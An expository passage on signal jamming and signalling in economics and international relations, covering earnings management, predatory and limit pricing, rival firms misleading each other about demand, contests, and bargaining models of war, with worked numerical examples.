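In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) questioned financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, at 401 firms. Of these, 78% said they would give up economic value for smooth earnings. The executives preferred this to adjusting the accounts within the rules, possibly because the accounting scandals of the time had made any adjustment look bad.

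The executives cared most about two benchmarks, earnings in the same quarter a year earlier and the analysts' average forecast. Missing one by a cent or two could bring a severe fall in the share price. Graham and colleagues suggest that this happens because investors believe most companies can "find the money" to reach a target, so they suspect that a company that fell just short has hidden problems, as in Stein's trap. Many executives thought they were choosing the lesser evil, and they may have been right if investors do react this way.

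The survey covers only executives who chose to respond. About 8% of those who received it by email did so, as did about a fifth of those at a New York conference, for an overall rate of 10.4%. The 78% figure measures what they said they would do, rather than what they did. It also concerns smooth earnings, whereas the manager in Stein's model pushes earnings up by the same amount every year. An executive who wants a smooth record will also hold earnings back in a good year, so an investor who expects smoothing can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed sum.

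*Earnings Quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2012), a later survey of 169 chief financial officers, reported that about 20% of firms manage their earnings. The earlier, higher percentage measured willingness, while this one estimates how common the practice is. If the lower figure is near the truth and investors cannot tell which firms manage their earnings, a correction that is right on average is wrong for every company. Suppose 20% of companies add 5 to their earnings and the rest add nothing. Investors subtract 1 from every company's earnings, so, ignoring luck, they underrate the honest companies by 1 and overrate the others by 4.

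Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal claimed in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* that companies destroy more value striving for earnings targets than investors lost in the high-profile frauds of those years. That is a strong claim to rest on a survey, and direct measurement has found smaller losses. In *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (2022, revised June 2026), Aghamolla, Fang and Fu describe the large-scale evidence of big losses as limited, and they cite work by Edmans, Fang and Huang that found modest long-run losses. Modest losses are compatible with Stein's model. In the worked example, the manager pays $1.45 for her last dollar, yet the company loses less than 1% of its earnings.

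The best-known field evidence on whether investors correct for bias concerns stock analysts, whose recommendations lean towards optimism, especially when their own bank has helped the company sell shares. Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar (2007) compared large and small trades on the New York Stock Exchange after recommendations came out. Large traders bought after a "strong buy", did nothing after a "buy" and sold after a "hold". Small traders took the words literally, buying after both kinds of "buy" and doing nothing after a "hold". Only the large traders corrected for the bias, perhaps because small traders were naive and perhaps because learning about analysts' conflicts of interest wasn't worthwhile for a small trade. The study doesn't test Stein's model, because a recommendation is an open statement and not a hidden change in the accounts.

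### A test from the fund scandal of 2003

Stein noted that signal jamming is worse than signalling in one respect. A costly signal gives investors some information, which may help them invest better, whereas earnings inflation that every manager practises gives them none. Aghamolla and colleagues ask whether cuts in research spending might be signals rather than signal jamming.

Their test uses the scandal of September 2003, when American regulators began investigating mutual fund companies that had let favoured clients trade on unfair terms. Other clients withdrew their money, and the funds sold shares in companies unconnected to the scandal. Those companies' share prices could fall even when nothing was wrong with them, and investors had trouble telling which falls reflected real trouble. In the model that Aghamolla and colleagues propose, the manager knows whether the trouble is temporary.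 If it is, she can cut research to report good earnings and so show that the company is sound. A company with lasting damage would lose too much by making the same cut.

The sample covers firms from 2000 to 2006. In an average quarter, 11.2% of them met or narrowly beat the analysts' forecast by cutting research spending. A company was 16.4 percentage points more likely to do this when the implicated funds' stake in it was one standard deviation larger, and 24.9 points more likely when its exposure was at or above the median than when it was below. Among the more exposed companies, those that met forecasts this way had better share returns around the announcement, even after allowing for how good the earnings news was, and better returns over the next three years than a matched group. Companies that beat forecasts by more than three cents a share showed no such pattern, which fits the idea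 that a strong company doesn't need the signal.

The announcement returns are stronger evidence than the three-year returns, which are easier to explain without any signal. A price that falls only because funds must sell should recover regardless of what the manager does about research. Aghamolla and colleagues chose comparison firms that were more likely to have suffered lasting damage, and we would expect those firms to do worse anyway.

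Research spending is also an odd place to look for hidden action because companies report it separately, as Stein himself noted, so investors can see that it fell but not why. The same data show a second effect that looks more like ordinary short-sightedness. Firms under more pressure from funds that had to disclose their holdings more often were also likelier to reach forecasts by cutting research, and the two pressures reinforced each other. The study therefore supports signalling in the special case where a manager knows that her company's trouble will pass, but it does not address Stein's case of an uninformed manager.

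### Making a newcomer doubt itself

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the belief under attack is one that the newcomer holds about its own prospects. Rasmusen describes the set-up as follows. A firm enters a market without knowing its own fixed cost, and it tries to work that cost out from its first profits. Those profits also depend on how hard the established firm competes, which the newcomer cannot observe. The established firm therefore competes harder than it otherwise would, hoping that the newcomer will blame its poor results on itself and leave. (Rasmusen finds it unrealistic that a firm would know its other costs but not this one. The argument needs only some lasting ingredient of profit that the newcomer is unsure of.)

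Older theories of predatory pricing had to explain why anyone would believe that the low prices would continue, since they hurt the predator too. Some answered that the predator had more money and could outlast its victim, others that it wanted to protect its reputation for fighting. In the signal-jamming model, the established firm makes no threat, so the model doesn't have to explain why anyone would believe one.

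Suppose the newcomer's lasting profit is θ a year, with a prior mean of 2 and a variance of 16. Its first-year profit is θ − a + ε, where a is the profit it loses to the established firm's hidden price cut and ε is noise, also with a variance of 16. The newcomer therefore gives its first-year profit a weight of 0.5 when it estimates θ, and it leaves if the estimate is below zero. The established firm gains 55 if the newcomer leaves, and a price cut of size a costs it a²/2. Its best choice is a = 3, and a newcomer that understands this adds 3 back to its first-year profit before estimating θ.

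| | Newcomer expects no cut | Newcomer expects a cut of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No price cut | 24% leave | 11% leave |
| Price cut of 3 | 43% leave | 24% leave |

In equilibrium 24% of newcomers leave, the same ones that would leave with no predation and no suspicion of it, so the price cut drives nobody out. But the established firm can't profitably drop it. Newcomers would still add back 3 and mistake normal competition for brilliant performance, so only 11% would leave. The firm would save the 4.5 it spends on the price cut but lose about 7 in expected gains.

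Predation still does damage by deterring entry. Without it, a newcomer in this example expects to earn 2 in its first year and 2.4 in its second, since it can leave if the first year goes badly. If entering costs 3, it enters. The price cut takes 3 off its first-year earnings, which leaves a total of 1.4, so it stays away. The established firm can therefore keep rivals out of a market with a price cut that would not change whether any rival already there leaves, and a court looking for firms that had been tricked into leaving would find none.

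The exit rate stays the same only because the price cut lowers every newcomer's profit by the same known amount, which the newcomer can add back. An example in *Predatory Pricing* works differently. A firm thinks there is a 30% chance that demand for its new product is high. It would earn $50,000 if so and $10,000 if not. The plant costs $30,000 and expected earnings are $22,000, so without more information the firm would stay out. For $5,000 it can test the product in one area first and build only if demand turns out to be high. The expected profit from that plan is 0.3 × $20,000 − $5,000, or $1,000.

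Now the established seller offers secret discounts in the test area, so high demand looks low. A newcomer that suspects nothing concludes that the market is poor. A fully rational newcomer expects the discounts and knows that a weak result is uninformative, but it can't correct for them by adding back a number, because they make the only two possible results identical. It saves the $5,000 and stays out of a market it would otherwise have entered 30% of the time.

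Kloosterman (2022), in *Signal Jamming in Repeated Games*, tested such a game in the laboratory. An entrant who does not know whether demand is high or low repeatedly faces an incumbent whose prices it cannot see, and learns only from its own profits. When demand is high, the incumbent can set a predatory price that causes the entrant a loss, as if demand were low. In theory, the players can reach the efficient outcome only if they are impatient, because an incumbent that cares about later rounds has more to gain from keeping the entrant out. Across three versions of the game with different discount factors, incumbents jammed more and outcomes were less efficient when the discount factor was higher, as the theory predicts.

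Contrary to the prediction, entrants mistakenly stayed out even when the incumbent was not jamming. Incumbents therefore faced no rival in some markets where they had not jammed, so a rival's absence is weak evidence that a price cut deterred it. The mistake also counts against the idea that manipulation succeeds only when its targets are gullible. An entrant that reads too much into one bad result will stay out, but so will one that suspects predation behind every loss, even though there was often no predation in this experiment.

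## Two rivals who each inflate the other's estimate of their strength

A manager tries to impress investors without having to judge them. Rivals usually do both at once, each looking for evidence of the other's strength while trying to appear stronger than it is.

Suppose two neighbouring armies each hold an exercise every summer and send observers to the other's. Neither army knows for certain how well its own troops would fight. Each can secretly rehearse, which makes the exercise go better without making the army any stronger. An army gains if the other's estimate of its strength rises, perhaps because the other then gives more ground in talks about the border. (An army that privately knew how much fighting it would bear would be signalling its resolve, which is a different problem.)

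### Why neither army can stop rehearsing

Suppose the stakes k are 10, the weight λ is 0.5 and a rehearsal of size a costs a²/2, so that c is 1. By the formula from the career-concerns model, each army spends 12.5 on rehearsal to make its exercise look 5 better than it otherwise would. Each also subtracts 5 from what it sees of the other's exercise. With the variances of the earnings example, the residual uncertainty on each side is still 50. The armies have spent 25 between them and know as much about each other as if neither had rehearsed.

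The table shows the four cases for army A, averaged over luck. Army B's table is identical.

| B expects A to rehearse by | A rehearses by | B's average error about A | Worth to A | Cost to A | A's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | +2.5 | +25 | 12.5 | +12.5 |
| 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −25 | 0 | −25 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | −12.5 |

Both armies would prefer the top row, but they cannot stay there. If B expects no rehearsal, A gains 25 by rehearsing in secret. If B expects a rehearsal, A loses 25 by skipping it. Rehearsing costs only 12.5 in either case, so neither army can credibly promise not to rehearse.

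A's loss comes from B's belief about A, not from B's rehearsals, although the situation looks like an arms race. A would rehearse by 5 even if B never rehearsed, and B's rehearsals do A no harm as long as A corrects for them. If B's observers could watch A's preparations, A could stop rehearsing and save its 12.5 even if B carried on. Each army is therefore separately in the same trap as Stein's manager. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player suffers from what the other does.

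An army that refuses on principle to rehearse has its strength rated 2.5 too low (third row of the table), because sophisticated observers assume it has rehearsed and discount its performance. A credulous observer, who took every exercise at face value, would judge this army correctly and overrate all the others by 2.5.

An honest army benefits only a little if observers know that a few armies are honest but can't tell which, as with companies that don't manage their earnings. If one army in ten never rehearses, observers subtract 4.5 from every army's apparent strength, and the honest army still loses 22.5.

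### Discouraging a rival in a tournament

The example took the stakes of 10 as given, but the amount each army spends on manipulation rises with the square of the stakes. At stakes of 20, each army would rehearse by 10 and spend 50. In a contest, the stakes depend on how a rival changes its behavior when its estimate changes.

*Feedback and Motivation in Dynamic Tournaments* (Ederer, 2010) models two workers who compete for one promotion. They work for two periods, and whoever produces more in total wins. Nobody knows either worker's ability, the workers can't see each other's effort, and after the first period the employer may announce the gap between their outputs. One might expect this possibility to make each of them work harder in the first period to demoralise the other.

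When output is ability plus effort plus noise, each worker learns something about her ability from the announced gap in first-period output, but neither has a reason to manipulate it. Both workers ease off in the second period if the gap is large, since a lopsided contest isn't worth much effort, and they ease off equally whoever is ahead. Extra output in the first period therefore widens the gap if a worker turns out to be ahead, which makes her rival relax, and narrows it if she turns out to be behind, which makes her rival try harder. These two effects cancel because the workers start out equal.

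Ederer gets a different answer when ability multiplies effort, so that each hour of work produces more if the worker is more able. A worker who thinks she is less able expects less from each hour, so she works fewer hours. This gives her rival a reason to make her doubt herself, much as Fudenberg and Tirole's established firm makes a newcomer doubt its prospects.

In an invented example, each extra unit of output raises the chance of winning by one percentage point, ability averages 10, and an effort of e costs e²/20 of the prize's value. If the employer announces nothing, each worker chooses an effort of 1 in each period. Now suppose the employer announces the gap in first-period output, ability has a variance of 4, and the noise in the gap has a variance of 8. Each unit by which a worker trails lowers her estimate of her own ability by about 0.24, so she works a little less in the second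 period and produces about 0.24 less. One more unit of first-period effort by her rival yields 10 units of output, which raises the rival's chance of winning by 10 percentage points directly and by another 2.4 by lowering the trailing worker's confidence. Both workers therefore raise their first-period effort to about 1.24.

Neither worker is fooled, because each knows that the other is working harder and allows for it. Average second-period effort is 1, the same as without an announcement. But if a worker stuck to an effort of 1 in the first period, her rival, expecting 1.24, would overestimate her own ability by about 0.6. If everybody knew both workers' abilities, the extra effort would disappear.

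As with Holmström's worker, the employer gains from this effort but the workers don't. The announcement also helps the employer in the second period, because on average it encourages the more able worker and discourages the other. These results depend on the type of noise, which Ederer chose so that a lopsided contest would not in itself reduce effort. With ordinary bell-shaped noise, a lopsided contest does reduce effort, and the announcement can then do more harm than good. In his numerical examples, announcing the gap raised total output when ability had a variance of 1 and lowered it when the variance was 0.5.

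### When it pays to look weak

The effects cancel in Ederer's simpler model because people try hardest against an equal. Contestants give up if they think the rival is far better and ease off if they think the rival is far worse. A contestant can therefore make a rival try less by seeming either much stronger or much weaker, and which works better depends on how strong the rival is.

Denter, Morgan and Sisak (2018), in *Showing Off or Laying Low?*, built a model around this choice. An incumbent, whose talent everyone knows, competes for a prize with a newcomer who alone knows her own talent. Each contestant's chance of winning is her share of the total effort, and talent means a lower cost per unit of effort. If both costs are known, the incumbent's effort is

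prize × newcomer's cost / (incumbent's cost + newcomer's cost)²

The table gives the incumbent's effort for a prize of 1,000 when she knows whom she faces.

| | Talented newcomer (cost 1) | Newcomer of equal talent | Untalented newcomer (cost 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong incumbent (cost 1.2) | 207 | 208 | 195 |
| Weak incumbent (cost 1.6) | 148 | 156 | 154 |

Both kinds of newcomer want the incumbent to try as little as possible, so they would like to seem talented to the weak incumbent and untalented to the strong one. Their preference switches where the incumbent's cost equals the square root of the product of the two newcomers' costs, which is about 1.41 here.

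Before the contest, the newcomer may show off, which wins her nothing directly and lowers her payoff more per unit if she has less talent. Against the weak incumbent, the talented newcomer gains 10 from being recognised and can prove her talent with a display that lowers her payoff by about 5. The same display would lower the untalented newcomer's payoff by twice as much, cancelling everything she gained from it.

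In this model, a newcomer can prove that she has talent but not that she lacks it. Against the strong incumbent, the untalented newcomer would like to prove her lack of talent, but any display she could manage would be easier for the talented newcomer, who also wants to look untalented and would copy it. So neither makes a display, and the incumbent keeps her initial belief.

Denter and colleagues illustrate this with a mystery swimmer at a high school meet. If he is Mark Spitz, an Olympic champion long past his prime, he should keep quiet, because the others would train harder if they knew. If he is Michael Phelps, he should leak his name to the press, because the others would see little point in trying.

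A newcomer who is better than the incumbent may therefore still do best not to show off. Suppose newcomers come with every cost between 1 and 2, and the incumbent's cost is 1.6. In the model, every newcomer with a cost below 1.28 shows off, and none with a cost above 1.6 does. Between 1.28 and 1.6, the choice depends on how common each level of talent is, so a newcomer with a cost of 1.5, who is slightly better than the incumbent, may not show off.

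Denter and colleagues conclude that showing off benefits both contestants, since the incumbent saves effort she would have wasted on a superior opponent. That is true of newcomers who show off. In the example with the weak incumbent and two equally common kinds of newcomer, the talented newcomer ends up 0.6 better off than if nobody could show off, and the incumbent gains 0.8 on average. The untalented newcomer loses 4.4, because not showing off now reveals that she is untalented and the incumbent tries harder against her. Newcomers as a group would therefore be better off if showing off were impossible.

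The same model gives a reason why many cultures frown on showing off. It lowers the total effort in the contest but makes the more talented person more likely to win, so a school might discourage it while a company searching for rare talent might not. In the two-type example, showing off lowers total effort only from 332 to 331.

### Which way to correct

The newcomer in this model knows her own talent, so she is signalling. But the incumbent's reaction depends only on the incumbent's beliefs, and a rival with no private knowledge can exploit that reaction too. If the army in the first example faced a stronger neighbour that would relax after seeing a feeble exercise, its stakes would be −10 instead of 10. It would stage its exercise 5 worse than it could, perhaps by leaving its best units at home, at the same cost of 12.5. Its neighbour would expect this and add 5 to what it saw.

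Observers again misjudge only the honest army, but this time they overestimate its strength by 2.5, because they add 5 to the result of an exercise that nobody has spoiled. This lowers the army's payoff by 25, because its neighbour is now more alert than it needs to be.

As with feints, observers can correct for manipulation only if they know which way their rival is shifting its exercise. Suppose half of all armies want to look strong, half want to look weak, and observers can't tell them apart, so their best correction is zero on average. Each army shifts its exercise by about 4.5, a little less than before, because observers treat the unknown shifts as extra noise and give the exercise less weight. An army that wants to look strong is overrated by about 2, which is worth 20 to it, while the shift lowers its payoff by about 10. Observers' residual uncertainty rises from 50 to about 55,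 and they judge an honest army correctly on average.

A rival's motive is easiest to guess when the two sides are clearly unequal. Near equality, the effort curve is flat at its peak, so it is hard to tell which way a rival would want to push the other's estimate, but the rival also gains least from pushing it there.

### Firms that mislead each other about demand

Competing companies face a similar choice of direction, although they usually want to shift the rival's view of the market. Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no production costs. The price is demand minus the two firms' total output, plus noise. Both firms expect demand to be 90 but don't know it exactly, and neither can see the other's output. If they thought only about the present, each would produce 30 and the price would be 30.

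A firm that secretly produces more pushes the price down, and its rival, seeing only the price, blames weak demand and produces less next year. With a weight of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, each firm produces 31.5 this year, and the average price is 27. Each earns 850.5 instead of 900. Each knows that the other is overproducing and allows for it, so next year their estimates of demand are right on average and the price returns to 30.

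A firm that cut its output back to 30 on its own would earn 4.5 more this year. But its rival would see a higher price than it expected, overestimate demand by 0.75 and produce 0.25 more next year. That would cost the firm about 6.7 in today's money, so it is better off continuing to overproduce.

Unlike the armies, these firms hurt each other directly, because one firm's extra output lowers the price at which the other sells. If only one firm stopped, the *other* would earn about 47 more. Their position is therefore closer to a true prisoner's dilemma, and each firm would gain much more if both held back than if it held back alone. Their customers, though, get more of the product at a lower price.

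Mirman and colleagues found that it is less obvious whether firms will overproduce or underproduce when each has its own product and its own uncertain demand. Each firm wants to influence what its rival believes about both products, and these two aims can conflict. If the firms are alike, both overproduce to make demand look poor, as above. But if both are almost certain about demand for firm 2's product, firm 1 may produce less than usual, presumably because a smaller output raises the price of its product and makes demand for it look strong. Firm 2 would then expect firm 1 to produce a lot in future, and would produce less itself.

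How firms compete also affects what each wants its rival to believe. *Misinformative Advertising* (Ruiz-Aliseda, 2009) summarises a 1985 model by Michael Riordan in which the expected price rises over time if each firm expands when the other cuts back, as in the example, where the price goes from 27 to 30. If the firms' decisions move together, as secretly set prices often do, the expected price falls over time. Each firm starts by charging more than it otherwise would. Its rival then sells more than it expected, concludes that demand is strong and keeps its own price up the next year.

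Ruiz-Aliseda's own model has visible prices and hidden advertising. Two firms don't know which of their products consumers prefer. If one advertises less than its rival expects, it sells less, and the rival takes this as evidence that consumers prefer its own product. Each firm uses this to soften competition in the next period, but Ruiz-Aliseda found that firms advertise too little only if advertising is expensive enough. In equilibrium each firm still learns how consumers rate the products. But the model has many equilibria, and the result comes from one he selected by restricting what a firm may conclude from a price it did not expect.

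All of these models depend on a hidden action. In *Strategic Information Manipulation in Duopolies* (Mirman, Samuelson and Schlee, 1994), each firm sees how much the other produces. A firm can still change its output to make the price more or less informative, which affects how far its rival's beliefs move, but it can't choose the direction.

### Rivals that jam each other year after year

In most of these models, the manipulation lasts for one period and the truth comes out in the next. Taub let it continue forever, in a market where demand keeps changing. His two firms both see some of the changes, and each also sees some that its rival can't. Price reflects all of them, plus some noise, so each firm can study past prices to work out what its rival knew.

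A firm that has privately learned about a lasting rise in demand would normally produce more for as long as the rise lasted, and its rival could spot this pattern in the price. The firms disguise the pattern by continuing to react to demand changes that both can see, even after those changes end. A public change that lasts only one period then has after-effects that resemble those of a private change. If private changes are short-lived, there is no lasting pattern to hide, and the firms respond to public changes normally.

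As the years pass, each firm learns more about its rival's old secrets, and an old secret that both firms know is in effect public. Both firms then use it for further jamming too, while the firm that first had the information responds to it less and less.

Taub simulated a case in which private changes had a serial correlation of 0.5, meaning that about half of a change carries over into the next period, while public changes had one of 0.1. The price would have had a serial correlation of 0.48 if the firms had ignored the information in it. With learning and jamming, it was 0.21. Taub concludes that price is not serially correlated at all, which overstates this result. The figure close to zero, 0.04, is for what remains of the noisy price after a firm removes everything it already knows. The firm would have to infer its rival's private information from this remainder, which looks almost like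 pure noise.

Jamming mainly affects how long the firms' responses last, and has a smaller effect on how much they produce. In the simulation, a firm's immediate direct response was 0.34 of a public change and 0.53 of a private one, compared with 0.33 and 0.5 under full information. These results depend on one set of assumptions, including free production and strategies that never change over time, so they illustrate how such a contest could go on but are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a real market.

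## Resolve and the risk of war: when the manipulator knows the truth

A government may not learn how well its troops fight until they have to, but it can find out its own resolve by asking its cabinet whether a border district is worth a war, which its rivals can't do. If it then tries to look more resolved than it is, it is signalling rather than signal jamming, because it knows the truth.

Governments don't always know themselves this well. In the preliminary draft *War as an Internal Information Problem*, Davis (2021) observes that theorists usually assume that states have perfect information about their own capabilities and resolve. The draft instead models a state whose information about itself is imperfect. A government that cannot tell how many casualties its public will tolerate is partly in the position of Stein's manager.

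Governments that know their own resolve can act differently from one another, unlike Stein's managers, who all inflate by the same amount. An irresolute government may copy a resolute one, or a resolute one may do something that an irresolute one would be unwilling to copy, so manipulation can leave a rival either worse or better informed than it would be without it. Rational rivals still hold beliefs that are right on average, but a government that does not manipulate risks looking weaker than it is.

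### Prices that signal costs

Limit pricing means keeping a price low to discourage newcomers. A newcomer who knew everything about the market would ignore today's price, since only competition after entry affects its profits. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information*, showed that limit pricing can make sense if the established firm privately knows something that matters to the newcomer, such as its own costs.

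Suppose a monopolist sells 10 − P units at a price of P, and each unit costs either 0 or 4 to make, with equal odds. With no threat of entry, the low-cost firm would charge 5 and earn 25 a year, while the high-cost firm would charge 7 and earn 9. A newcomer would earn 4 against a high-cost firm and nothing against a low-cost one, before paying an entry cost of 1 or 3 that only the newcomer knows. Entry would cut the high-cost firm's profit the next year from 9 to 2.75.

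The low-cost firm can't prove its costs are low by charging 5, because a high-cost firm could copy that price, losing 4 this year but saving 6.25 next year by keeping newcomers out. At a price of 4.50, the high-cost firm would lose exactly 6.25 by copying, so the low-cost firm charges 4.50 and gives up 0.25 of profit. In this *separating* outcome, each kind of firm charges a different price, so newcomers can infer its costs. They enter all the high-cost markets and none of the low-cost ones, as they would if they had known the costs. The price cut doesn't keep out any additional newcomers, but a low-cost firm that skipped it would look like a high-cost firm pretending to have low costs.

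In a *pooling* outcome, both kinds of firm charge the same price, say 6. Newcomers learn nothing and expect to earn 2 before their entry cost, which is the correct average of 4 and 0. Those with an entry cost of 1 come in, and those with an entry cost of 3 stay out. If 70% of newcomers have the higher entry cost, the entry rate falls from 50% to 30%. If only 30% do, it rises to 70%, and the monopolists' secrecy attracts competition. (The outcome is fragile. It requires that newcomers treat any other price as a sign of high costs and that competition would hurt the low-cost firm badly.)

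Milgrom and Roberts reached the same conclusion in general. Limit pricing can make entry less, equally or more likely, but it cannot systematically bias what newcomers expect to earn. Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda (2015), however, found in *Equilibrium Persuasion* that manipulation tends to favour the manipulator when signals are noisy and the observer faces a yes-or-no decision.

The distortion may also vanish if someone else knows the truth. In *Oligopoly Limit Pricing* (Bagwell and Ramey 1991), a newcomer observes several established firms that all know the industry's costs. The firms cannot coordinate to deceive the newcomer, and in the separating equilibrium that survives refinement, they charge their normal prices.

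### Why a correct belief does not prevent war

War destroys things both sides could have kept, so it is puzzling that rational governments fight instead of agreeing on the division they expect the war to produce. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) states the puzzle formally. States A and B must divide a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost them c_A and c_B. A prefers any share above p − c_A to fighting, and B prefers any division that leaves A less than p + c_B. Since both costs are positive, there is always a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war.

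Fearon needed three assumptions for this: p has a true value, neither leader enjoys gambling, and the two sides can divide the prize. He thought the last was usually safe, because states can add money or other issues to a deal. They could also use a lottery, as he noted Mafia dons have done to share out construction contracts.

Now suppose each side wins a war half the time and war costs A 0.1. War costs B 0.1 if it is resolved and 0.4 if it is not, and A thinks the two types are equally likely. A makes a single offer, which B can accept or reject by going to war. A resolved B expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting, so it accepts an offer of 0.4 or more. An unresolved B expects 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so it accepts an offer of 0.1 or more.

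| A offers B | If B is unresolved | If B is resolved | A's average | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | A keeps 0.6 | A keeps 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.1 | A keeps 0.9 | War, worth 0.4 to A | 0.65 | 50% |

A therefore offers 0.1 and fights half the time. A's belief about B is correct on average, because half of all Bs really are resolved. A knows that war destroys 0.2, but it gambles because the safe offer gives an unresolved B 0.3 more than it would have accepted. If q is A's belief that B is resolved, the gamble is worth 0.9 − 0.5q to A, so A prefers the safe offer only if q is above 0.6.

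The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. In the example, both sides agree that the odds are even, but uncertainty about B's costs is still enough to cause a war.

A could ask B whether it is resolved, but the answer would be cheap talk, because an unresolved B would gain 0.3 if A believed it was resolved. Fearon showed that such an announcement changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war. A resolved B has no reason to make an effort to convince A, since it gets 0.4 whether A offers that much or fights. This is because A makes the only offer in the example, so B cannot bargain for more.

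Fearon's main case is July 1914. On 21 July, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because the Germans knew Russia had a reason to say this whatever it intended. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor was also hiding how far he backed Austria's plans, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and Fearon suggests the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

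Fearon's example of a disagreement about strength is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it told them so. Both cases make the mechanism plausible, but Fearon chose them to illustrate his argument, so they can't show how many wars start this way.

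His claim that talk conveys nothing also depends on states negotiating over a single issue. Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, modelled states that negotiate over two issues and found that costless threats can then change beliefs a great deal. A threat over one issue is most convincing when the threatened state is thought to be highly resolved on that issue, presumably because a bluffer would rather press where its opponent is likely to give way.

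Proof can also be easy to provide. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) gives the example of Bismarck, who showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria during hard negotiations in 1887. Lindsey concludes that leaders have found many easy ways to reveal their capabilities credibly, but that strong and weak states may both keep quiet even when disclosure takes no effort. If so, the obstacle is often that governments don't want to reveal the truth, and easier ways of proving it would not help.

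### Sinking costs and tying hands

When talk is worthless, a resolved government can try to do something an unresolved one would not. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways of doing this. A leader can *sink costs*, by spending money that is gone whatever happens, or *tie hands*, by making a public commitment that will hurt only if the leader backs down. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the second idea to the economist Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s, when the United States was trying to make its promises to distant allies believable.

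Suppose B holds an island that A would like to seize. B is equally likely to be resolved, valuing the island at 10, or unresolved, valuing it at 2. Each side wins a war half the time, and B loses 2 by fighting, win or lose. Fighting is therefore worth 3 on average to a resolved B and −1 to an unresolved one, which would give up the island instead. Four out of five As value the island at 4 and lose 3 by fighting, so they would seize it from an unresolved B but would rather stay away than fight. The fifth is eager and attacks no matter what.

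Without signals, every A seizes the island, because half of all Bs give it up, and there is war whenever B is resolved.

B could sink costs by holding an expensive naval parade that adds nothing to its fighting power. Deterring the ordinary As is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to an unresolved B and 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 to a resolved one, so only a resolved B will hold a parade that costs 1.6.

B's leader could tie B's hands by promising on television to defend the island, because breaking the promise would lower B's payoff by 3 through lost support at home. An unresolved B that has made the promise would rather fight, for a payoff of −1, than break it, for −3. Its threat is now genuine, so ordinary As stay away from any B that has promised.

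| | Resolved B gets | Unresolved B gets | Average | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signals | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Sinking costs | 7 | 0 | 3.5 | 10% |
| Tying hands | 8.6 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 20% |

The figures follow the pattern Fearon found in his model. Leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, because they lose nothing by making a promise that works, but this makes war more likely. In the example, the extra wars happen when an eager A attacks an unresolved B that would otherwise have given up the island.

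Signals can also make war more likely, as Fearon noted in 1995. If nine Bs out of ten are resolved, ordinary As stay away even when nobody signals, and the chance of war is 18%. If it becomes customary for leaders to promise to defend the island, ordinary As will take silence as an admission of weakness, so every leader has to promise, and the chance of war rises to 20%. The promises deter no additional As. Resolved Bs gain nothing, and unresolved ones are slightly worse off. This is much like a signal-jamming rat race, except that the waste is extra wars.

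Real military moves usually both sink costs and give a state more reason to fight. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that a state pays for mobilising its troops whatever happens, and that mobilising also raises its chance of winning. In his model bluffing becomes possible again. The island example shows one reason. If B replaces the parade with a mobilisation that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%, an ordinary A expects −1.8 from a fight instead of −1. A will then stay away even if about 30% of the Bs that mobilise are bluffing, compared with 20% for the parade.

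*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* uses historical data to estimate the effects of audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home for backing down. In 78% of the pairs of countries it covers, counting A facing B separately from B facing A, raising one country's audience costs makes that country stand firm more often, and in 75% it makes the opponent concede more often. Higher audience costs also encourage countries to start conflicts, contrary to earlier statistical studies. These results are predictions of a game-theoretic model fitted to the data, so they depend on the model correctly describing how governments reason.

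### Feigning weakness

In late September 1950, the United States had to decide whether to continue into North Korea. China threatened to intervene but took none of the obvious steps, such as preparing Beijing for air raids, that would have made the threat believable. It then secretly moved more than 300,000 troops across the border. They marched over mountain roads, and officers could shoot anyone who broke the rules for hiding during the day. Even in late November, the American command estimated that it faced no more than about 70,000 Chinese troops. On the 24th, General MacArthur launched an offensive that he expected to end the war by Christmas, but a Chinese counter-attack shattered it.

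Showing those troops early might have deterred the Americans. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, attributed the secrecy to two conflicting aims. A strong state wants its opponent to know its strength while they bargain, but it wants the opponent to be unprepared if bargaining fails and they fight.

In Slantchev's model, a state that knows whether it is strong or weak demands a share of the prize. Its opponent either accepts or fights, and can pay to arm before fighting. In an example that fits his conditions, a strong state wins 90% of the time against an unprepared opponent and 60% against a prepared one, while a weak state wins 10% and 0% of the time. War costs each side 0.1 of the prize's value. Arming costs the opponent another 0.15, so it is worthwhile only against a strong state. The state is equally likely to be strong or weak.

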